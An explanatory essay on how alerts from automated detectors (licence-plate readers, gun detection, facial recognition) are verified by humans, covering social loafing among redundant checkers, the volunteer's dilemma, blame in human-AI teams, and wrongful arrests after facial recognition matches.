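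The officer can't see some things from the driver's seat. The owner may have got the car back last week without anyone updating the record. Or the plate may be linked to a warrant for a person, in which case reading it correctly confirms the car but not who is driving. Darkness and traffic can also make the plate hard to read, which is a good reason to follow the car for a while before doing anything else.

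Reading the plate and confirming the record catch different errors. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 hits, 50 are correct, 30 are misread plates and 20 come from out-of-date records, and that each check misses only one of the errors it can catch.

| Checks made | Hits left | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Officer reads the plate | 71 | 50 | 70% |
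| Owner confirms the record | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Both | 52 | 50 | 96% |

Two checks work so well here because each uses evidence the other lacks. A second officer rereading the same plate would add much less and might make the first officer less careful.

An officer who knows that the system has flagged a car may misread its plate as the one he expects. If he read the plate aloud to the dispatcher before seeing the plate number in the alert, his reading would provide an independent check and take almost no extra effort.

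### How the four compare

| Verifier | Evidence | Independence | Time | Power to stop the action | Who bears the harm of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Camera images, but little knowledge of the place | Low, because the detector used the same images | Seconds | Strong until someone calls the police, weak afterwards | Mostly the person flagged and the customer |
| Record owner | The warrant or theft report, but not the person or car | High for the record, none for a misread plate | 10 minutes or an hour to answer | Can block an arrest, but not the first stop | Mostly the person held |
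| Separate unit | Other databases, or a patient's full chart | Moderate to high, if staff look beyond the alert | Minutes to hours | Strong if nobody else gets the alert first | The traveller or patient |
| Acting party | The actual plate, person or scene | High, if the officer looks before reading the hit | Often seconds | Complete | The person stopped, and sometimes the officer |

The last column is much the same in every row. The person flagged bears most of the harm of a false alarm and has no say in how carefully anyone checks it. Moving the check to someone else in the chain doesn't fix this, but a designer can make the verifier bear some of the consequences, as verified response does for alarm companies and as NCIC does by cancelling the records of agencies that don't answer.

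The party with the best evidence about an alert is often not the one with the most power to stop the response. The party that acts on the alert can always stop, but in an emergency it may be the worst choice for the only check, because an officer may have drawn his gun by the time he can see a student's hands. The vendor can stop a false alarm before anyone moves, but it knows the least about the place. A school office could do better than either in a case like the clarinet, if the police wait for its answer.

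It makes sense to start with the errors the detector is most likely to make and ask who could recognise them. If the likely error is an outdated record, the record's owner should check it. If the detector is likely to mistake harmless objects for guns, the verifier should be someone who can see the place or reach a person there. A separate unit is worth paying for when alerts are frequent, the evidence is in files and the response can wait for hours. Escobar and colleagues warn that Kaiser's version may not be feasible for many hospitals, since Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals. Whoever acts on the alert should make any check that takes only seconds, even if someone else has already verified it.

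### Acting before the check is done

Sometimes waiting is itself dangerous. The choice follows the same reasoning as a detector's threshold, with *p* as the chance that the alert is real and *F* as the harm of acting if it is false. In place of the harm of a miss stands *D*, the harm added by waiting if the alert is real. The acting party should act now if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

When *p* is 0.01, *D* must exceed 99 times *F*. If a first review raised *p* to 0.16, as in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, *D* would have to exceed only about five times *F*.

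*D* is easy to overestimate because it is only the extra harm done during the wait, which is usually much less than the whole harm of a shooting or a burglary. If a safety office can answer in two minutes, *D* includes only the extra harm done in those two minutes. A faster verifier makes *D* smaller, which strengthens the case for waiting for her answer. *D* may also be close to zero when the suspected burglars have already left.

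*F* depends on which action is taken, and it is the term a designer can change most. Suppose sending armed officers to confront an innocent student does 100 units of harm, and locking the school's outside doors for five minutes does 1. If *p* is 0.01, sending the officers before the check is done makes sense only if delaying them would add more than 9,900 units of harm. Locking the doors before the check makes sense if delaying that would add more than 99. The chance of a gun is the same in both cases, but locking the doors by mistake does a hundredth of the harm, and someone can unlock them again.

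Locking the doors also affects the decision about an armed response. If the locks keep a possible gunman outside, a two-minute wait before the police confront anyone is less dangerous, so *D* for the armed response falls. The school can lock the doors at once, which does little harm if the alert is false, and check the alert during the wait.

Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. The principal can end a full lockdown, but by then children have been hiding in a band room, and some will remember it. A dispatcher can call back a patrol car by radio, but only if the cancellation reaches the dispatcher. At Kenwood, the police had helped to cancel the alert and still sent officers. Locked doors may also trap people with a gunman who is already inside.

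The rule as written assumes that the check, once finished, gives the right answer. Real verifiers make mistakes both ways. Suppose they wrongly stop a share *m* of real alerts and wrongly pass a share *e* of false ones, and let *M* again be the harm of a miss. Acting now then makes sense if

*p* × [(1 − *m*) × *D* + *m* × *M*] > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*) × *F*.

If *p* is again 0.01, both error rates are 5%, and a missed threat is 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the left side is larger even when *D* is zero. In that case, a check that wrongly dismisses one real alert in twenty isn't worth following, however fast it is. The remedy is a more careful check, or a first step mild enough to take on every alert. For armed officers at a school, the ratio is probably far below 2,000, because a false alarm could itself end in a death.

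Nobody can estimate all this while looking at a picture of a possible gun. The organisation should do it beforehand and write down, for each kind of alert, which actions people may take at once, which must wait for verification, and who verifies. It should count the harm to the person flagged in full, even if none of it falls on its own staff. Kaiser's alerts give up to 12 hours' warning, so *D* is small for the few minutes a nurse needs to read a chart. A hold-up alarm in a shop leaves no such margin, so cities that require burglar alarms to be verified before they send officers still respond to hold-up alarms immediately.

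## Why adding checkers can reduce checking

A designer who can't choose between the vendor, the record owner and the responders may have all of them check. In theory, more checkers should miss fewer errors. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of an inspector who spots a faulty part 70% of the time. If a second inspector is equally good and works independently, the pair misses only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the faulty parts. A third such inspector reduces the misses to 2.7%.

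The calculation assumes that inspectors make different mistakes and that each tries as hard as she would alone. The first assumption fails if they share a blind spot, and the second fails if they leave the work to one another, which is called diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists call it social loafing when a person puts less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone.

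### Bystanders in an emergency

The best-known experiment on shared responsibility followed a 1964 *New York Times* report that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing. Later research showed that the report was badly exaggerated, but it led two psychologists to ask whether the number of witnesses might itself explain why nobody helps.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put each student alone in a room with headphones and a microphone. The students thought they were discussing college life with others over an intercom, but all the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student could not find out what anyone else was doing about it. The researchers timed how long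 each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

The main comparison involved 52 women. The last column of the table, calculated with the paper's formula, shows how often no one in a group of that size would have reported the seizure before the voice cut out.

| Other bystanders | Students | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that nobody in the group had |
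|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | About 15% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | About 15% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | About 16% |

Each student was much less likely to act when she thought others could hear, but because there were more people who might act, five bystanders together were about as likely as one to have got help by the time the voice cut out. The groups were slower, though. After 45 seconds, which may be nearly all the time an alert about a gun leaves, a lone bystander had about a 50% chance of having helped, while nobody in the largest groups had.

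The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to help. Afterwards, students in the groups said they had known others were listening but that this hadn't affected what they did, although the reporting rates show that it had. An investigator who asks the recipients of an alert whether they relied on each other may get the same sincere but mistaken answer.

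Later work supports a smaller effect. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results covering more than 7,700 people in a meta-analysis and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, such as those with an attacker present. One explanation is that danger makes the need for help obvious. Another is that people are more willing to step in when others can back them up.

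Evidence from real streets looks even more favourable. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were there.

This conflicts with the intercom experiment less than it seems to. Philpot and colleagues mainly asked whether anybody helped, and someone in a crowd may well help even if each member is less likely to act. People in a street can also see whether anyone has stepped in. Someone who gets an alert on her phone usually can't see what the other recipients are doing, so her situation is much more like that of the student with the headphones. A fight is also plainly real, whereas an alert from a system that is nearly always wrong is easy to doubt.

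### Two people watching one machine

Checking an alert also differs from helping a stranger because it is paid, repetitive work in which the reviewer usually finds nothing wrong. Experiments on people who monitor automated systems resemble it more closely. Dietlind Cymek and her colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin have run several, mostly with students at computer screens.

In a 2007 experiment by Julia Domeinski and colleagues, people monitored an automated process either alone or believing they had a crewmate. Those who believed they had one checked the automation less often and were more likely to miss its failures. But the people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair could have done little better, so the experiment could not show whether a second person was worth adding.

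Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tried to settle that in their 2016 paper *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 people, all but one of them students. Each ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, which meant ordering supplies, changing the coolant and monitoring an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and proposed what to do. To check a diagnosis, they had to open two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure, and compare them with it. Some did all three tasks alone. The others handled the supplies and coolant alone but shared the monitoring with a partner at the next desk, and they knew that only the pair's joint result would count.

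People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner each checked 85. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked, the pairs covered 125. That is about 13 more than one person working alone, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18).

If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and had chosen which diagnoses to check at random, they would have covered roughly 137. Because of loafing, the pairs got only about half the improvement expected from a second person. The experiment had so few participants that the real benefit could be somewhat larger or smaller.

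The gap between the two groups also grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and those with a partner checked slightly less. Nobody knows whether the gap would keep growing over an eight-hour shift. The automation never made a mistake during the experiment, which is realistic for a very reliable system, but it means the researchers counted checks rather than errors caught.

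*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected to hear only how their team had done found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, these pairs did no better than one person. When pairs expected to hear how each partner had done, each partner checked about as much as a person working alone, and the pairs found more failures than one person did.

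Studies of flight crews had similar results. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people flying alone. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to report, and just as likely to follow an automated instruction that the other instruments contradicted. That second mistake is the closest match in these experiments to acting on a false alert. Cymek and colleagues report that a 2001 follow-up by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, also on aircrews, found no clear benefit from the second person. Neither study measured how hard each person was checking, so the crews may have loafed, or both people may have trusted the machine.

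If two people are barely better than one, a larger team might be worse. In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites. In his example, as Cymek and colleagues describe it, each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Teams of two or three still do better than one person, but performance declines in larger teams and eventually falls below that of one person. The 15% is an assumption, and the experiments described here included no teams larger than two.

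### Checking after someone else

A chain, where alerts reach one stage after another, is quite different from two people watching the same screen at once. The next person may also know what the last one decided, and experiments on sequential checking suggest that this knowledge matters a lot.

In a study that Cymek reviews, people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already checked. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors if the first had done very well, but not if the first had done badly. Similarly, in a study of ultrasound images of a copper part, telling people that their partner was highly experienced made no difference once they could see that he had found only 66% of the flaws.

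A second check is there for the days when a good first checker is tired. Checking less carefully after a good checker makes some sense, because fewer errors are left to find, but it makes the second check less useful on those days.

This may help explain who checks carefully in a real alert chain. A safety office that cancels almost every alert it gets has learned that the vendor's approval means little, so it has good reason to look closely. An officer who rarely sees an alert may know only that two earlier stages have approved it, which would make him the most likely to trust them.

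Cymek and Dietrich Manzey tested how seeing a partner's results affects effort in a 2022 study of quality control in chemical production. The second person put in much less effort when she could see the first person's ratings and the first person was very reliable. When the ratings were hidden, neither person reduced their effort. In both versions, the pairs caught more defects than people working alone, even when the second person put in less effort.

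In that study, people had two other tasks at the same time. In her 2024 experiments, Cymek gave people only one task, modelled on breast cancer screening. They searched 320 grey, noisy images for the letter E and ignored the letter F. Only about a tenth of the images contained an E. Each image was blurred except where the participant placed a small sharpening window, so the computer could record where each person had looked and for how long.

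In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither partner could see what the other had marked. People in pairs showed no sign of loafing, as they searched as much of each image as people working alone, and for as long. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for single inspectors and about 65% expected from two single inspectors working independently. Pairs also raised more false alarms, about 3 per pair over the whole experiment, compared with 1.6 for someone working alone.

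In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner but that a script had placed. For the first three-quarters of the session, the script marked every target correctly. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work. People working alone took 7.6 seconds, and the difference between them and the second inspectors could easily be chance, so the second inspectors did not show social loafing in the strict sense of working less hard in a group than alone.

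The script then stopped marking anything, as if the partner had lost concentration, with nine targets remaining. On average, second inspectors found 3.05 of them, people working alone found 3.2 and first inspectors found 4.0. Chance could again explain these differences. Pairs did better than single inspectors here too, finding 6.1 of the nine. But Cymek formed those pairs afterwards from people who had never seen each other's work, so the figure may overstate how well pairs do.

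These results are the best evidence that a second check can be worthwhile. But the scripted partner never marked a harmless spot, which is the mistake that matters most for false alerts, so the experiment can't show whether the second inspectors would have removed such a mark. Someone who reviews a gun detector's alerts spends nearly all her time removing wrong ones.

The first checker may also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering in pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The rest got boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The robot was a prop, and the marks were again scripted. The marks were perfect for three blocks of 80 pictures, but in the fourth they left out five defects.

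Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet in the first three blocks, both groups uncovered about the same share of each board and took about the same time. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed, much as pilots can look at a display without noticing that it shows the wrong setting.

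If so, a log showing that a reviewer opened an image for eight seconds is weak evidence that she checked it. The finding is fragile, though. The reported *p*-value is 0.029, but the test statistic would give about 0.07 on a two-sided test, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The students may also have trusted an accurate machine instead of leaving the work to a teammate. That would be automation bias, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

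### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used second checkers for decades, often by having two nurses confirm a medicine before one of them gives it. If double checks worked as well as simple arithmetic suggests, hospital records should show a large drop in errors.

Studies of double-checking medicines don't clearly show a benefit. In 2020 Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 of them and found too little evidence to say that double-checking led to fewer errors or less harm than a single check. An older randomised trial on Australian wards, published by Kruse and colleagues in 1992, did find a benefit. Nurses working in pairs made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines given, compared with 2.98 for nurses working alone. That is a reduction of more than a quarter, but a second nurse had to attend more than 1,000 times to prevent one error.

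A more recent study suggests why the results are so weak. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give more than 5,000 doses to children in an Australian hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did some kind of double check nearly every time, but the second nurse worked out the answer independently for only 36 doses, or 1%. In almost all the other checks, the first nurse had given the second information about what to expect, which the researchers call a primed check. They found no significant link between the required checks and fewer errors.

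One study found fewer errors when nurses double-checked a dose that the rules allowed them to give alone. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have chosen to check, or perhaps careful nurses are the ones who ask for a second opinion. The study only observed what nurses did, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

In interview studies that Cymek cites, nurses say that double-checking can weaken each person's sense of responsibility, that people skip it when they are short of time, and that the second checker may defer to a more senior colleague. Deference may matter as much as laziness, because a junior dispatcher who doubts an alert approved by a police sergeant has to contradict the sergeant as well as look at the picture.

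Adding a second checker has also had mixed results in breast cancer screening, where many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Some of the studies Cymek reviews found that this caught slightly more cancers, another found no difference, and in one the extra false alarms outweighed the gain. Hiding the first radiologist's opinion from the second slightly improved detection and slightly increased false alarms. None of these studies measured how hard the radiologists were looking, so they can't show whether loafing was the reason for the small gains.

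### The volunteer's dilemma

Even attentive, honest and rational people might leave a check to others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed this in 1985 with a game called the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose *N* people receive the same alert. Any of them can check it, but whoever does loses *c* in time and trouble. One check is enough. If nobody checks, each of them loses a larger amount, *b*. They decide at the same moment and can't talk to each other.

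Anyone who checks pays *c* for certain. Anyone who doesn't will lose *b*, but only if none of the other *N* − 1 people checks either. Let *q* be the chance that a given person doesn't check. The game has one equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, and in it both choices must cost the same on average, because otherwise everyone would switch to the cheaper one:

*c* = *b* × *q*^(*N* − 1).

Solving this for *q* gives (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)). The chance that all *N* people fail to check is *q*^*N*, which works out as

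(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

The table shows the result when a missed check is ten times as costly as a check, so that *c*/*b* is 0.1.

| People who get the alert | Chance that each one checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 15 | 15% | 2.3 | 8.5% |

A sole recipient always checks, because *b* is larger than *c* and nobody else will do it. With 15 recipients, as at Kenwood, about one alert in twelve goes unchecked, even though on average more than two people check each alert. The group does more work than one person would and still gets a worse result, because some alerts get several checks and others get none. As *N* grows further, the chance that nobody checks approaches *c*/*b*, or 10%.

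The game has other equilibria, and some are much better. If everyone knows that one particular person will check, the others have no reason to, and she has no reason to stop, because nobody else would check. There is one such equilibrium for each person in the group. The group lacks a way to choose between them, and a duty roster provides one.

Several of the assumptions rarely hold for alerts. The most important is that whoever fails to check suffers the loss. Most of the harm of a false alert falls on the person flagged, so a reviewer's own *b* may be smaller than *c*, in which case she won't check even if she is the only recipient. Naming one reviewer as the verifier solves the problem of many recipients, but her employer must still give her a reason to care whether the alert is correct.

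The game also assumes that one check is as good as several. Real checkers miss things, and a second checker may catch what the first did not. Because the game leaves out this benefit, it makes extra checkers look worse than they are.

Real recipients can often communicate too. A button for telling the others "I'm checking this" would stop them from duplicating the work, provided that whoever presses it then checks. Without one, people may wait to see whether someone else starts checking. The game doesn't model time, so it leaves out this delay, which was the main drawback of a larger group in the intercom experiment.

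People don't behave quite as the equilibrium predicts. When Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith had people play the game for money in a study published in 2017, each person volunteered less often in a larger group, as predicted. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as the group grew, when it should have risen. In the intercom experiment, that chance hardly changed. We can therefore be much more confident that each person will do less in a larger group than that the group as a whole will do worse.

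### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

When several people share responsibility for preventing a mistake, it is also hard to say afterwards who was responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computer systems in 1996. A failure may involve a company that wrote the software, another that installed it and an operator who used it, and each can blame the others or the computer.

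An alert chain has the same structure. The vendor can say it only forwarded an image for assessment, the control room can say the vendor had approved it, and the officer can say he responded to the report he was given. All three statements may be true. Thompson proposed holding individuals responsible for their own contributions, which requires a record of who did what.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which the wrong person gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the human closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it, even though she had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot handed control back to the pilots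 without warning and much of the public discussion then focused on the pilots' errors.

The two accounts are compatible. Before an accident, each person can assume that checking is someone else's job. Afterward, people look for a human who could have prevented it, and the last reviewer to press "approve" is easy to find. Who has to pay damages is a separate legal question.

Two sets of experiments from 2026 test parts of this. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a bank team that had handled loan applications badly, for example by discriminating against some applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system doing the same work, and nothing in the story showed which of them had caused the mistake. Participants rated one human member's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

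In all four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, people held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 points (48 against 41) to 14 points (66 against 51). It appeared for both serious and minor mistakes, and even when people imagined themselves as the human on the team, who had done nothing wrong in the story. The researchers argue that people see an AI as less free to act, so they look to the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it.

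The studies used imagined cases, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. The effect was also small in the first study. Still, the results support one part of Elish's idea, since the human got more of the blame just for having a machine as a partner. Participants did not rate a company that had built or bought the system, so the studies can't show whether the extra blame protects such a company.

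Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible people feel as supervisors by having 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. After a video of each emergency, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

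People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. The group with one option also made the best decisions, because in the first nine emergencies the AI always left the correct action available. Participants could reject every option, but they did so in only 44 of about 2,800 decisions, and the researchers doubt that rejecting them all felt like a real choice.

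The reviewer of an alert may be in a similar position. Suppose her screen shows a highlighted gun and a large "confirm" button, and rejecting the alert means filling in a form and explaining herself to a supervisor. If this leaves her with only one option in practice, the drone study suggests that she will feel less responsible for the result, and the bank studies suggest that others will hold her more responsible because she was working with a machine. Combining these findings means extrapolating from two very different tasks, and none of the studies measured whether feeling less responsible made people check less.

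### What brings the effort back

Individual feedback has the most direct support. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, loafing largely disappeared among the pairs who expected individual feedback, though they did the same work on the same system as the other pairs. They were to receive the feedback only after the experiment, so the difference came from expecting it rather than from being corrected during the work. Whether the effect would last through months of night shifts is unknown, and a reviewer who has never heard back about any alert would probably stop expecting to.

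Telling people they are accountable may not be enough to make them check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which airline-type cockpit automation went wrong, and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. The instruction had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever they had been told. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable. It is unclear why the instruction failed when the prospect of feedback worked in Berlin. Professional pilots, unlike students at a screen, may already expect someone to judge their performance.

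When Skitka and colleagues taught participants about automation bias, the participants followed fewer wrong instructions from the automation but missed just as many problems that it had failed to report. Following fewer wrong instructions is the more useful improvement for a reviewer whose main job is to reject false alerts.

Keeping results separate also seems to help. Neither the 2022 chemical study nor the 2024 image study found loafing when the second person couldn't see what the first had decided. A second reviewer has to know about the alert, but not that a colleague has already approved it. If she described what she saw in the plain image, her answer would be more useful than a second approval. But she would have to repeat all the work, and Cymek found no obvious difference in how many targets the pairs caught with and without shared marks. The evidence therefore supports hiding results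 more as a way to keep up effort than as a way to catch more errors.

The volunteer's dilemma and the intercom experiment both support naming one person to check an alert. In the experiment, students who thought that they alone had heard the seizure were nearly three times as likely to report it in time as those who thought four others had. A 1970s field experiment by Thomas Moriarty tested a situation that neither covers, in which several people are present but only one has the job. One researcher left a radio on a blanket at a New York beach, and another pretended to steal it. When the first researcher had asked a neighbour to watch his things, 19 out of 20 neighbours tried to stop the thief, compared with 4 out of 20 when he had only asked for a light. The comparison included just 40 people, and watching a radio for a few minutes is easier than watching alerts all night, but few results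 in this field are as large.

No study described here tested any of these remedies in a working alert chain. Nearly all the monitoring experiments used students, lasted less than two hours and had no real consequences. Most of the recent ones also come from a single research group, although it has published results that contradicted its own predictions. A control room could test the remedies cheaply by mixing in alerts already known to be true or false, much as airports add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. It could then compare shifts that have a named verifier with shifts that share the job.

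The verifier named on the roster also has to be present. If she is at lunch and, under the procedure, "any available member of staff" should step in, the group faces the volunteer's dilemma again until she returns. A named deputy avoids this, as long as both always know which of them is on duty.

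## What counts as a check, and arrests after facial recognition matches

Even a diligent verifier may add little if she looks only at the picture that misled the person before her. In the earlier example, a reviewer received 1,000 alerts and passed on 59, of which about 16% were real. If an equally accurate second reviewer checks those 59 and his mistakes are independent of hers, he passes on 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 9 real alerts and 2.5 false ones, so about 78% are real. If he repeats her judgement instead, all 59 go forward and the share stays at about 16%.

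Most second reviewers fall in between. In a simple model, the second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's judgement in a share *r* of cases and judges independently in the rest. He then passes *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.95 of the real alerts and *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.05 of the false ones.

| How often he repeats her judgement | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
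| Never | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| 10% of cases | 9.1 | 7.2 | 56% |
| 25% of cases | 9.1 | 14.2 | 39% |
| 50% of cases | 9.3 | 26.0 | 26% |
| Always | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

If he repeats her judgement just one time in ten, the share falls from 78% to 56%, because most of the alerts that reach him are false. He would stop 19 out of 20 of those false alerts if he judged for himself, but every one on which he repeats her judgement goes through.

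A second reviewer can repeat the first reviewer's mistakes without knowing what the first decided. An umbrella held at an odd angle may look like a gun to both of them because they are looking at the same frame. A second camera or a call to someone in the building would help, but hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second wouldn't. Rules that require two people to confirm a result, as the EU's do for some biometric identifications, therefore give much less protection if both people compare the same two photographs.

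A control room can estimate how independent its reviewers are by giving two of them the same set of alerts already known to be false and counting how often both pass the same one. If each wrongly passes 5% and their errors are independent, both would pass about one in 400. If both pass one in 40, the second reviewer is passing about half of the false alerts that the first passed.

### The officer's own look

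Facial recognition matches are especially hard to check by eye. Police use the technology in two main ways. Live systems scan passers-by for people on a wanted list, while retrospective searches suggest a name for an unknown person in a photograph. In a retrospective search, an operator submits the photograph, known as the probe image. The software converts the face into a set of numbers called a template, compares it with the templates of stored photographs and lists the closest ones. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent and is there because they look like the culprit. An officer who then compares the faces is checking the match by the same resemblance that produced it.

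Police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at his parents' home in Southampton. They arrested him over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, where he had never been. According to Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Thames Valley Police's software had matched him with footage of the burglar. The police had his photograph only because officers had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. He says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. The police held him for almost ten hours and released him at 2 a.m.

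The force apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. It said the arrest was based on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" that he matched the man in the footage, and that racial profiling had played no part. The force treats this assessment as a separate reason for the arrest, but the officers compared the faces after the software had matched them, so automation bias may have affected what they saw.

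A fresh look can still help. Choudhury says officers at the police station laughed when he asked whether the footage looked anything like him, and that the officers who came to interview him told him they knew from the pictures that he wasn't the suspect. If he is right, the differences were obvious to people who hadn't made the original comparison, but they saw the pictures only after the arrest.

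The software may also have been unusually likely to misidentify him. Research commissioned by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, found that at certain settings it produced false positives for 4.0% of Asian faces and 5.5% of black faces, but only 0.04% of white faces. The force told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". People often find it harder to tell apart faces from other ethnic groups, so a human reviewer can make the same mistake as the software. It is not known whether that happened here.

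### What a "93% match" means

The facial recognition match to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, included a number. He is suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. Most of the details come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), so they are one side's allegations.

On 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer later used his phone to photograph the security footage on the restaurant's screen. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell of the Jacksonville Beach police, sent images to neighbouring agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through facial recognition and replied by email. In his notes on the reply, O'Connell recorded "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

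A third agency, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, ran the system that produced the match, according to the ACLU of Florida. Dillon sued all three agencies in June 2026 but dropped Pinellas from the amended complaint a month later.

The 93% figure is a similarity score, which measures how close two templates are, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the restaurant. Some systems give the score as a number up to 1,000. To turn a score into a probability, an officer would need to know how many innocent people score as high. The Pinellas database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose one innocent person's image in a million scores 93% or more against a blurry probe, which would be about 38 images. If the culprit is also in the database and scores as high, he is one of about 39 people, and without other evidence Dillon's chance of being him is about 1 in 39. If the culprit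 isn't in the database, Dillon's chance is zero. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the calculation treats every image as a different person, but it shows how a high score can go with a low probability.

Dillon's lawyer, Nate Freed Wessler, called the 93% score "meaningless" in News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO*. That is a slight overstatement, because a higher score from the same system does mean that it measured the faces as more similar. But O'Connell had no way to judge how much weight to give the score. The complaint alleges that the sergeant didn't tell him how many candidates the search had returned, what they had scored or how poor the probe image was, and that there is no sign O'Connell asked.

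### Why the line-up agreed with the software

In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The warrant application presented her choice alongside the match, as if they were two separate kinds of evidence against him.

Her choice was much weaker evidence than it looked because of how police build a line-up. They place the suspect's photograph among those of "fillers", people known to be innocent who look like the suspect. When software has chosen an innocent suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, he will usually look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do. The better a witness remembers the culprit's face, the more likely she is to pick the innocent suspect. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, makes a similar point in Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of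 facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*.

The size of the problem depends on how often witnesses pick an innocent lookalike. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If the suspect initially has a 16% chance of being guilty, her choice raises that to just over half. But if she would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, her choice raises it only to about 19%. These rates are invented, but the 19% is close to the result for the second reviewer who usually repeats the first one's judgement.

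A second witness doesn't solve this, because the same resemblance may mislead both. In another case, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, over the sale of a stolen car. Facial recognition software had rated him an 85% match. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) found that the only other investigative step anyone had identified was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the witness and his brother. The sheriff's office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor.

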